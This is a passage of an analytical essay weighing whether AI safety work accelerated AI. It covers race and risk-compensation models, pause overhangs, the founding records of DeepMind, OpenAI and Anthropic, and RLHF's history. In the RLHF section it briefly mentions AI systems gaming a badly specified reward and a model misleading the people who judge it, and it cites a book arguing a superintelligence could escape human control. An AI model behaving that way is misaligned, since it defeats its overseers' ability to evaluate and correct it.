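The two models reach opposite conclusions about openness. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, the race stops because nobody can get ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes no safety precautions when the capability gap is zero. Their teams can still win by cutting precautions when they are level on capability, whereas Gan's laboratories have no other way to pull ahead. Gan adds that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. Whether sharing knowledge is dangerous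 therefore depends on what advantage a reckless developer would still have afterwards.

### How much of a safety gain a developer spends

Safety work can backfire without any rival, through the same risk compensation that critics expected from drivers with seat belts. Suppose each unit of capability carries a 1 percent chance of an accident (*h*) and a developer builds a system of 20 units (*C*). Small chances accumulate, so the total risk is

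1 − exp(−*h* × *C*),

or 18.1 percent, where exp is the exponential function. Safety research then halves *h* to 0.5 percent. If the developer still builds 20 units, the total risk falls to 9.5 percent. The total depends only on *h* multiplied by *C*, so it returns to 18.1 percent if the developer doubles capability to 40 units. Anything beyond 40 is a true backfire.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *notes on risk compensation*, works out what a rational developer would do. The developer's expected payoff is the chance of survival times the value of surviving:

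exp(−*h* × *C*) × (*C* + *k*).

The essay measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, so each unit adds the same amount. The constant *k* is how much better the developer thinks life without advanced AI is than a catastrophe. A little more capability raises the second factor in the proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first in the proportion *h*. The developer stops when the two are equal, which gives

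*C* = 1/*h* − *k*.

A developer who chose 20 units of capability when *h* was 1 percent must have a *k* of 80. When *h* halves, the same developer chooses 200 − 80, or 120 units, which is six times as much, and the total risk rises from 18.1 to 45.1 percent.

If the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, *k* is zero. The developer then builds 100 units before the research and 200 after, and the risk stays at 63 percent. In Hirschman's terms, the research is futile. The research lowers the risk only if the developer thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe.

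A cautious developer who values life without AI holds back when each unit of AI is dangerous, and safety research removes that reason for holding back. The essay gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be hardly any crashes, so early safety gains increased the number of accidents. Later gains made each flight safer, because passengers would have gained very little from more reckless flying.

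The aeroplane case points to the most important assumption, that capability has no ceiling. If our developer lacks the money or knowledge to build more than 30 units, the total risk after the research is 13.9 percent. If 20 units was already its limit, the research delivers its full benefit.

A commenter on the essay objected that AI companies weren't holding back much, so safety work had little restraint to remove. The author agreed that this was true at the time but expected it to change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 weaken the objection, since a company that pauses for safety is holding back.

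*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models the same trade-off between safety and capability among competing companies. A safety breakthrough makes any given system safer, but it also lets companies move to riskier, more capable systems to beat each other, which can cancel the whole benefit. Once extra performance costs too much, further safety gains do reduce risk.

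Safety research therefore helps most when companies are careless, because careless companies are already building the most capable systems they can. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the tool, says in a footnote to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that safety research can even raise total risk. This would require a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins, and the group considers it highly unlikely in practice.

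In Gan's model of the race, faster capability work offsets part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the pace stays the same, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they then reach the goal after about 17 months instead of 18.

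In Gan's example, better safety research brings powerful AI a month closer but still makes the world safer. In the inequality from the first section, *d* is 12 percentage points and *m* × *r* is about 3. For the larger improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

The table puts these responses into the worked example.

| Response after research halves the risk per unit | Capability | Total risk |
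|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't respond | 20 | 9.5% |
| The offset is as large as in Gan's race | 25 to 27 | about 12% |
| The developer responds but cannot pass 30 units | 30 | 13.9% |
| Break-even | 40 | 18.1% |
| The developer responds and has no ceiling | 120 | 45.1% |

These models assume that developers weigh safety against usefulness fairly precisely. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions this, since developers don't necessarily choose safety measures by how much safety each one adds for the usefulness it gives up. A company that adopts a measure because its staff or a regulator insists on it may not trade any of the added safety for more usefulness.

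Jensen and colleagues look at the price of computing power, which bears on the charge that safety-minded people helped to equip the companies that are racing. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows as the power *β* of what they spend on it. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow as the power *α* of what they spend on safety, and shrink as performance rises to the power *θ*. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, the odds change by a factor of

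2^(*α* − *θβ*).

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 1/2. If *θ* is 2, which means better systems are much harder to make safe, the factor is 0.71, and odds of 4 to 1 against a disaster fall to 2.8 to 1. If *θ* is 1/2, the factor is 1.19 and the odds against a disaster improve. For identical developers, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

They also consider subsidising the careful developer. A large enough subsidy makes the outcome as safe as desired, because rivals can't compete and the favoured developer can slow down. Subsidising a developer who is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes things worse, because it tightens the race. A donor who backed a careful laboratory would need to know which case applied, and nobody has measured *θ* for real AI systems.

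### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could be harmful even if developers never respond to them. They imagine a climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Giving it to her would be wrong because she would fall from higher up.

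Their argument about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

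The conclusion is that we shouldn't provide safety measures.

An invented example illustrates the role of the first premise. Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, and its first failure does damage equal to its power at the time. If the chance of failure each year is *f*, the average wait for the first failure is 1/*f* years. Safety work that halves *f* from 20 to 10 percent moves the average first failure from year 5 to year 10 and doubles the expected damage.

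But the danger may end, either because researchers learn to build safe systems or because AI stops getting more powerful. In that case, some of the failures that safety work postpones never happen, and the expected damage is the sum of *t* × *f* × (1 − *f*)^(*t* − 1) over the dangerous years *t*.

| How long the danger lasts | Expected damage, *f* = 20% | Expected damage, *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
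| 10 years | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 years | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Forever | 5 | 10 |

With these numbers, safety work reduces the damage if the danger ends within 12 years and increases it if the danger lasts 13 or more. The argument holds only if failure is certain, or nearly certain, over a long enough period.

Cappelen and colleagues call the view that safety can keep ahead of danger "optimism". They reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing harm takes precision that causing it doesn't. Even if AI's powers to protect and to destroy stay equal on average, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. These are decent reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that the danger will never end.

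Others would accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage, as a net does for a climber. Critics of this approach reply that repairing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that a net may delay the fall. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock face, which make a fall less likely and let the climber slow herself down, could be a great idea. Many AI safety measures may be more like handles than chalk. For example, a limit on what a system can access makes an accident less likely and reduces the damage if one happens.

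A third group of replies is that the first failure is the wrong thing to count. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You obviously should, even though the first attack would then be much worse. The paper's answer is that catastrophe from AI isn't certain in the way the attacks are, and that an early failure might prompt precautions that prevent a later one.

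This answer assumes that an accident sets back AI development as a fall sets back a climber. A climber who falls is back on the ground, perhaps injured, and may never climb again. After an accident, an AI company keeps its chips, staff and methods, and can carry on from near where it stopped. An early, small failure is better than a late, large one only if it prevents the later one. The authors respond to the objection that people learn from failure by saying that their reasoning applies to each new climb in turn, but that assumes each climb starts from the bottom.

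They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract funding, which will make powerful AI arrive sooner. This is the acceleration charge itself, but they present it as a possibility and give no evidence that it has happened.

### Pauses and stored-up computing power

The overhang argument is an objection to pausing AI development. During a pause, developers stop training stronger models, but companies keep making chips and building data centres. When the pause ends, developers use all the accumulated hardware to train models, so capability jumps and people have less time to adjust than they would have had with steady progress.

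Gan's equations allow a rough calculation. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Research speed grows as the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. The research done between month *a* and month *b* is proportional to 2^(*b*/12) − 2^(*a*/12). Without a pause, reaching the goal takes 18 months and 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83, units of research.

If laboratories pause for the first 12 months, they reach the goal in the month *T* at which 2^(*T*/12) − 2 = 1.83, which is about month 23. The year-long pause delays the goal by only five months. The same method works for a pause that begins halfway up Gan's scale of capability, a point the laboratories reach after about 15 months.

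| | Goal reached after | Time spent working on the second half |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause at the start | 23.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 12-month pause at the halfway point | 28.6 months | 1.5 months |

Both pauses delay powerful AI, but the computing power stored up in the meantime cancels more than half of the delay from the early pause and very little of the delay from the late one. After the late pause, however, laboratories cover the second half of the scale in about half the usual time.

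A supporter of the overhang argument therefore has to show that the faster finish does more harm than the delay does good. It might, because researchers may need time with nearly finished systems to learn how they fail. But in Gan's model the faster finish also has an advantage, because part of the danger builds up with every month a powerful system is in use.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that computing power keeps growing at the same rate during a pause. Companies buy chips because they expect to make money from better models. If they believed a pause would be long, they would probably buy fewer chips, and less computing power would accumulate.

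The benefit of pausing is also an assumption in Gan's model. Gan set the rate at which safety knowledge builds up so that a 12-month pause, with computing power held constant, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's example. At the racing pace, an extra month then removes about 2 percentage points of risk, which is a value for *r* in the earlier inequality. If safety knowledge doesn't build up, *r* is negative and slowing down only adds danger. People who disagree about pausing mostly disagree about how fast safety knowledge builds up.

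### Testing the assumptions

Researchers can test some of the behaviour these models assume. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

The experiment's result fits the race models, where a trailing team can win only by taking more risk than the leader. It fits less well with the model of rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where, if hostility is moderate, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Players in a game also have no regulators, customers or safety staff to answer to, so the experiment is only modest evidence about companies.

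A model can show that a backfire is possible and under what conditions. Someone who claims that a particular safety method increased total risk would need to show that the developer had been holding back, that the method led it to stop holding back, and that capability then grew by more than the break-even amount. Someone who claims that founding a careful laboratory made a race worse would need to show that the laboratory added a competitor rather than replacing one. None of these models is based on observations of a company doing either, and their numbers are assumptions.

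## The documentary record of how DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading companies trying to build AGI, all had founders or early backers who feared it. Some of their emails, grant papers and court testimony are now public, so we can check how much that fear contributed to the companies' founding. These records are good evidence of who met, who paid and what people said they wanted, but they don't reliably show how much sooner AI arrived.

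### What Torres and Ellen allege

Torres's main example in Salon is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has called AGI by far the biggest risk of this century. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and signed its pause letter in 2023. He had invested early in DeepMind, and in 2021 he put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Elon Musk also signed the letter, and announced his AI company, xAI, four months later.

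Torres gives Eliezer Yudkowsky the largest role. Yudkowsky started the mailing list SL4 in 2001 and the website LessWrong around 2009, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on both. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Summit, which began in 2006, with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Torres connects Yudkowsky to Anthropic through Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's posts persuaded that AGI might destroy humanity. Torres thinks there would probably be no race today without people like these, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. Torres is a longstanding critic of the movements around Yudkowsky and wants governments to stop taking their advice, which gives Torres some reason to rate their influence highly.

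Ellen's case starts at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whose history of OpenAI Ellen quotes at length, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Colleagues who preferred smaller steps lost the argument. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should get ahead and then use its lead to make the models safe before releasing them. OpenAI instead opened GPT-3 to customers in 2020, and researchers at other companies began asking for money to build large models of their own.

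In 2021 Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Ellen sees a cycle that had by then happened twice. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, which Google already owned, and Amodei's group founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each company recruited people who worried about safety, and each came to depend on a technology giant. Google bought DeepMind, Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic.

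Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and thinks that nobody can make AGI safe enough. The second view puts *d* at about zero in the inequality from the first section, so almost any speed-up is a backfire.

The table grades each link in these two accounts. A link is established if documents, or people with opposing interests, agree on it. It is plausible if it fits the record but so do other explanations, and unsupported if the record contains little evidence for it.

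| Link | Did it happen? | Did the company depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Singularity Summit led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Tallinn invested in DeepMind | Established | Unsupported |
| Fear of AI in Google's hands led Altman and Musk to start OpenAI | Established | Plausible |
| Yudkowsky's writing, or Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, led them to start it | Plausible | Unsupported |
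| A funder worried about AI gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | Established | Unsupported |
| Investors worried about AI paid for Anthropic's start | Established | Plausible |

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the explicit goal of creating AGI. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit that year. Torres writes that Hassabis then followed Thiel back to his mansion, asked for money and received $1.85 million. Tallinn invested in 2011, and Ellen puts his stake at 1 percent.

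Altman endorsed much of this story on 3 February 2023. In a post that the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

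Torres concedes that Altman was partly trolling. Yudkowsky had been publicly blaming companies like Altman's for humanity's coming end, and Altman's post made Yudkowsky look responsible for what he was complaining about. Altman also wants AGI to arrive, so he meant the credit as praise and lost nothing by giving it. He knows firsthand how OpenAI started, but he was not a founder of DeepMind.

Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, also had an ordinary commercial reason to invest. Shortform (2026) summarises a podcast in which Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said that Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm, championed DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. Mallaby also said that Thiel encouraged his partners to make contrarian bets of this kind. A summary of a podcast is weak evidence, but it is compatible with Torres's version. DeepMind's founders could have been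 introduced to Thiel through the conference, and his firm could have invested because it hoped for a large return.

It is much harder to argue that DeepMind needed the conference. Thiel had co-founded the conference, so he was already interested in AGI, and $1.85 million is not a large sum in venture capital. Few investors would have listened to Hassabis in 2010, which supports Torres's argument. But in 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began hiring in the field and buying start-ups. A founder who failed to raise money in 2010 could probably have raised it within two or three years.

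Yudkowsky's early projects did not all aim at caution, either. The Summit covered the promise of AGI as well as its dangers, and the SL4 list's stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", meaning the moment when AI starts to improve itself. To the extent that people on the list wanted AGI sooner and got it, their work did not backfire. The irony Torres sees depends on judging what Yudkowsky did in 2001 by what he wants now.

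### Why Altman and Musk started OpenAI

DeepMind's clearest effect on the race was to frighten OpenAI's founders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released in Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI, starts with an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran.

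In June Altman proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". The two men had also discussed a public letter about regulation, which Altman suggested holding back until the project was under way.

So Altman wanted to build advanced AI safely and before Google did, not to slow AI down. The perversity thesis would therefore apply to OpenAI only if the company turned out to be less safe than Google would have been.

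OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it had produced any research. In November 2015 Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others didn't. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI must hire the best people in the world or lose.

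Within a month of launching OpenAI, its founders also heard an argument that the project could backfire. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out, told Musk that releasing OpenAI's research to everyone might increase the danger, and linked to a blog essay that argued this. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to share less as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed in one word. None of them discussed whether publishing would make AI come sooner.

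Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine much cleverer than people could escape their control. Musk recommended it in August 2014. Altman praised it in February 2015, in a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he wrote to Musk about starting a laboratory, so it is plausible that the book had some influence. But neither man mentions Bostrom or Yudkowsky in the published emails between that message and the launch. They write about Google, Facebook and DeepMind. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's influence, because lawyers and OpenAI chose which emails to release, and Altman's 2023 post suggests that there was some.

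### What the Musk trial added

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him testifying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported him saying that Google had all the money, computers and talent at that time, with no counterbalance. He also claimed credit for recruiting Sutskever and for getting Microsoft's chief executive to answer the phone.

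Musk had reasons to tell the story this way. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he acknowledged on the stand that his company xAI, which competes with OpenAI, is for-profit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he told jurors OpenAI was a non-profit because he worried about safety and control by companies like Google. But in a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, he questioned the non-profit structure and said an ordinary corporation with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better.

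Altman isn't an ideal witness either. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that he admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", and that five witnesses called him dishonest.

Still, Altman and Musk agree about why they started the company. Altman, in a private email, and Musk, in sworn testimony eleven years later, both described fear of Google as central. Tech Emails, a site that publishes the trial exhibits, lists a message in which co-founders tell Musk they share his worry that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". Opponents in court rarely support each other's account by accident, so this is the best-established link in the chain.

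The court did not decide whether OpenAI kept its founding promises. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits. The jury was advisory, but as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. She said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding about the deadline.

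### The 2017 grant

The best evidence that AI safety money went to a company racing to build AI is a page published by the donor. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that works on large-scale risks, recommended $30 million for OpenAI, paid over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance with one other board member.

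OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, while noting that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. It expected the benefit to come mainly from the partnership. It reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks, and that a funder closely involved with OpenAI could encourage safety research there and make the subject more respectable. It didn't discuss whether the money might also make AI come sooner. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the page that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

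Ellen's claim that the grant kept OpenAI afloat after Musk left in 2018 is doubtful. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit (Fortune, 2024), so the $30 million grant was a little over a fifth of roughly $135 million. If OpenAI spent that total evenly between its launch in December 2015 and the creation of its for-profit arm in March 2019, the grant paid for about nine months.

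Running short of money sooner wouldn't necessarily have slowed OpenAI down. A defender of the grant on the funder's side, who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have turned to commercial investors sooner, so the grant may have delayed that turn. The defender also saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, which is fair, since it had already been running for more than a year.

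One critic replied that research of this kind is a gamble. If each $1 million buys an independent 1 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent, with $100 million and 73 percent with $130 million. So the grant could have made a difference if OpenAI was short of money. But if OpenAI could have collected the $1 billion its backers had announced, a breakthrough was nearly certain with or without the extra $30 million. The backers gave far less than they announced, though nobody can know what they would have added if OpenAI had been about to close.

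Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought that Open Philanthropy's grant mattered because it endorsed OpenAI as a safety project, not because of the money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Ellen makes the same argument. The endorsement could have drawn in researchers who would otherwise have stayed away, and testimony from some of them would be good evidence that it did. Without such testimony, the effect on OpenAI's speed is a guess.

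### "Others would have built it"

Amodei's team expected that if they did not scale up GPT, another company soon would. Quite a lot of evidence about the technology supports this. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, and published it in June 2017. That December, a team at the Chinese company Baidu showed that a model's errors fall predictably as its training data grows.

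Other companies were also building large models. In October 2018, Google's BERT had 0.34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, a fifty-fold increase in sixteen months. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion, that May. If the largest models outside OpenAI had kept growing at the same rate, one would have reached GPT-3's size nine or ten months after Turing-NLG, about half a year later than OpenAI did.

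Half a year is probably too low. Google and Microsoft had OpenAI's earlier models to learn from and compete with, and each step up in size costs more than the last. Executives also had to agree to pay. Hao reports that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, and that Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them. Leaders at Meta turned down similar requests. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology with no clear use.

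Hao's reporting is the strongest evidence for Ellen's estimate of a few years. The two sides can agree that Google's engineers could have built something like GPT-3 in 2021 and still disagree about whether Google would have let them. Hao's reporting is also a problem for the founders, because Altman justified OpenAI in 2015 by the expectation that Google would build AGI first, and on Hao's account Google was in much less of a hurry than he feared. He could hardly have known that, since Google had just bought a company whose stated goal was AGI.

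Even if OpenAI did bring large language models forward by years, people worried about safety weren't solely responsible. Ellen acknowledges that Sutskever officially directed the scaling and that Alec Radford, who developed the first GPT, was not part of the safety circle. In Hao's account, Sutskever, Brockman and Altman had their own reasons to back the giant model. Without Amodei, OpenAI might have built GPT-3 anyway, in smaller steps.

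### Anthropic's split, money and promise

Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei and several colleagues complained to board members about Altman. Hao writes that they felt he had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting dissenters believe they had a say. She adds that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. The group left quickly because the cost of training a leading model was climbing, and a new company would soon be unable to catch up. So Anthropic's founders planned from the start to train models that could compete with OpenAI's.

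People who feared AI supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Besides Tallinn, the first round included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whom Karnofsky advised to invest. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million in non-voting shares, four times the size of the first round. Anthropic might have found other backers, since its founders had built GPT-3 and commercial investors did arrive later. But raising $500 million from ordinary investors would have been hard in early 2022, before ChatGPT showed that such models could sell. It is therefore more plausible that Anthropic depended on safety-minded money than that OpenAI did.

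Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, made a testable statement about speed. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to release Claude only when the gap between it and publicly available AI had narrowed. In April 2023, journalists obtained an investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available.

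Ellen regards the presentation as a betrayal. But Ellen concedes that no Claude model released over the next two years was a major advance on the state of the art, and that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI. The evidence fits a company that avoided being the first to release advances while spending heavily to keep up. It was still another competitor, and in Gan's race model an extra laboratory raises the danger even if it never leads.

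The best evidence that Anthropic sped up a rival concerns ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic's chatbot sped up the race even though Anthropic had held it back to avoid doing so. The report relies on unnamed employees, however, and OpenAI already had the underlying model. It released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, so unless GPT-4 would have attracted less attention, the rumour brought the boom forward by a few months at most.

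However, Anthropic's founding took several of the people behind GPT-3 away from OpenAI. Their departure could have slowed OpenAI as much as competition with Anthropic sped it up, and neither company's records show which effect was larger.

### "A careful company at the front improves the rest"

Open Philanthropy relied on this argument in 2017, and Amodei's "race to the top" is a later version of it. Supporters can point to one clear case of imitation. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied developing stronger models to having stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. The British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit that autumn, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, although its staff had been lobbying British officials for the idea.

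Imitation is only a benefit if the thing copied makes AI safer. Christiano, who had become a trustee of Anthropic a month earlier, argued that even the early policies meaningfully reduced risk, because they created urgency about safeguards and made a pause more likely if a company couldn't meet them. He also said the policies were no substitute for regulation. Ellen argues that the policies were weaker than the risk management other industries already use, and that they helped companies put off binding rules. The two agree on what the companies published but disagree about what governments would have done without the policies.

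There is little evidence that careful people inside a company can steer it. Supporters of the 2017 grant say that Karnofsky's board seat led to improvements, but that confidentiality prevents them from describing any. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's board removed Altman with Sutskever's help, but Altman returned within days.

Leading the field might also discourage competitors. Willison quotes an email that came out in the Musk case, in which Altman told OpenAI's board in October 2022 that one of its plans would help discourage rival models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." The motive could be either safety or market power. If OpenAI hoped its lead would keep others out of the race, the opposite happened. It released ChatGPT two months later, and Google, Meta and investors in China started spending far more on models of their own.

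### How many months?

The expected speed-up from a given influence depends on two quantities that no email contains. One is *p*, the chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI, or a close equivalent, without that influence. The other is *L*, the number of months by which OpenAI's existence brought powerful AI forward. The expected speed-up is roughly *p* × *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 50 percent for the fear of AI in general and 20 percent for Yudkowsky's writing. Suppose also that *L* is either 36 months, in line with Ellen's guess, or six months, from the comparison of model sizes.

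| | *L* = 36 months | *L* = 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI in general (*p* = 50%) | 18 months | 3 months |
| Yudkowsky's writing (*p* = 20%) | 7 months | about 1 month |

With the invented figures used earlier, safety work that lowered the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points broke even at ten months. Only one of these four estimates is longer than ten months.

The founding emails and the trial testimony help to estimate *p*. They are strong evidence that fear of AI had some influence on OpenAI, and they point to a smaller role for Yudkowsky than Altman's post does. But *L* depends on when Google's executives would have decided to spend heavily on language models without ChatGPT, and Google's internal papers from 2020 to 2022 would be much better evidence of that than anything OpenAI's founders wrote to each other.

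## Estimates of how much safety research added to capability

The effect of research is somewhat easier to assess than the effect of founding a company. A technique has a publication date, we can check whether rivals copied it, and some developers have published estimates of their technique's effect. Critics most often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed and OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT.

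### How RLHF works and where it came from

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results, so somebody has to define a good result in code. That is easy for chess, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. A program trained on a bad formula will do what the formula rewards rather than what people wanted, and safety researchers feared the same failure in much more powerful systems.

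In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and colleagues published a method for getting around the problem. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip, and the program learned from their choices. People had to judge less than 1 percent of the program's behavior.

With a language model, the process has four steps.

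1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)). A lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two points means 88 percent.
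4. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty if the model drifts far from where it started. The reward model only roughly copies human judgement, and too much training against it produces answers that score well but read badly.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains why he worked on the method. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge what a model does and train it on their judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was too expensive to be practical, so they took no interest in the harder problems that would follow, such as a model capable of misleading the people judging it. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could move on to those problems.

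Getting reinforcement learning from human feedback to work on language took longer than Paul Christiano expected. A prototype in mid-2017 looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI finished a first version in 2019, while colleagues were building GPT-2, and Christiano's follow-up brought the method close to commercial quality. In January 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with this method. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed that November, with similar training, a newer model and a free chat window. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

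RLHF mostly makes a model's existing knowledge easier to use, and so easier to sell. Any acceleration therefore comes mainly through money and attention.

### Days or weeks

Christiano published his retrospective about two months after ChatGPT's release. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He placed himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten.

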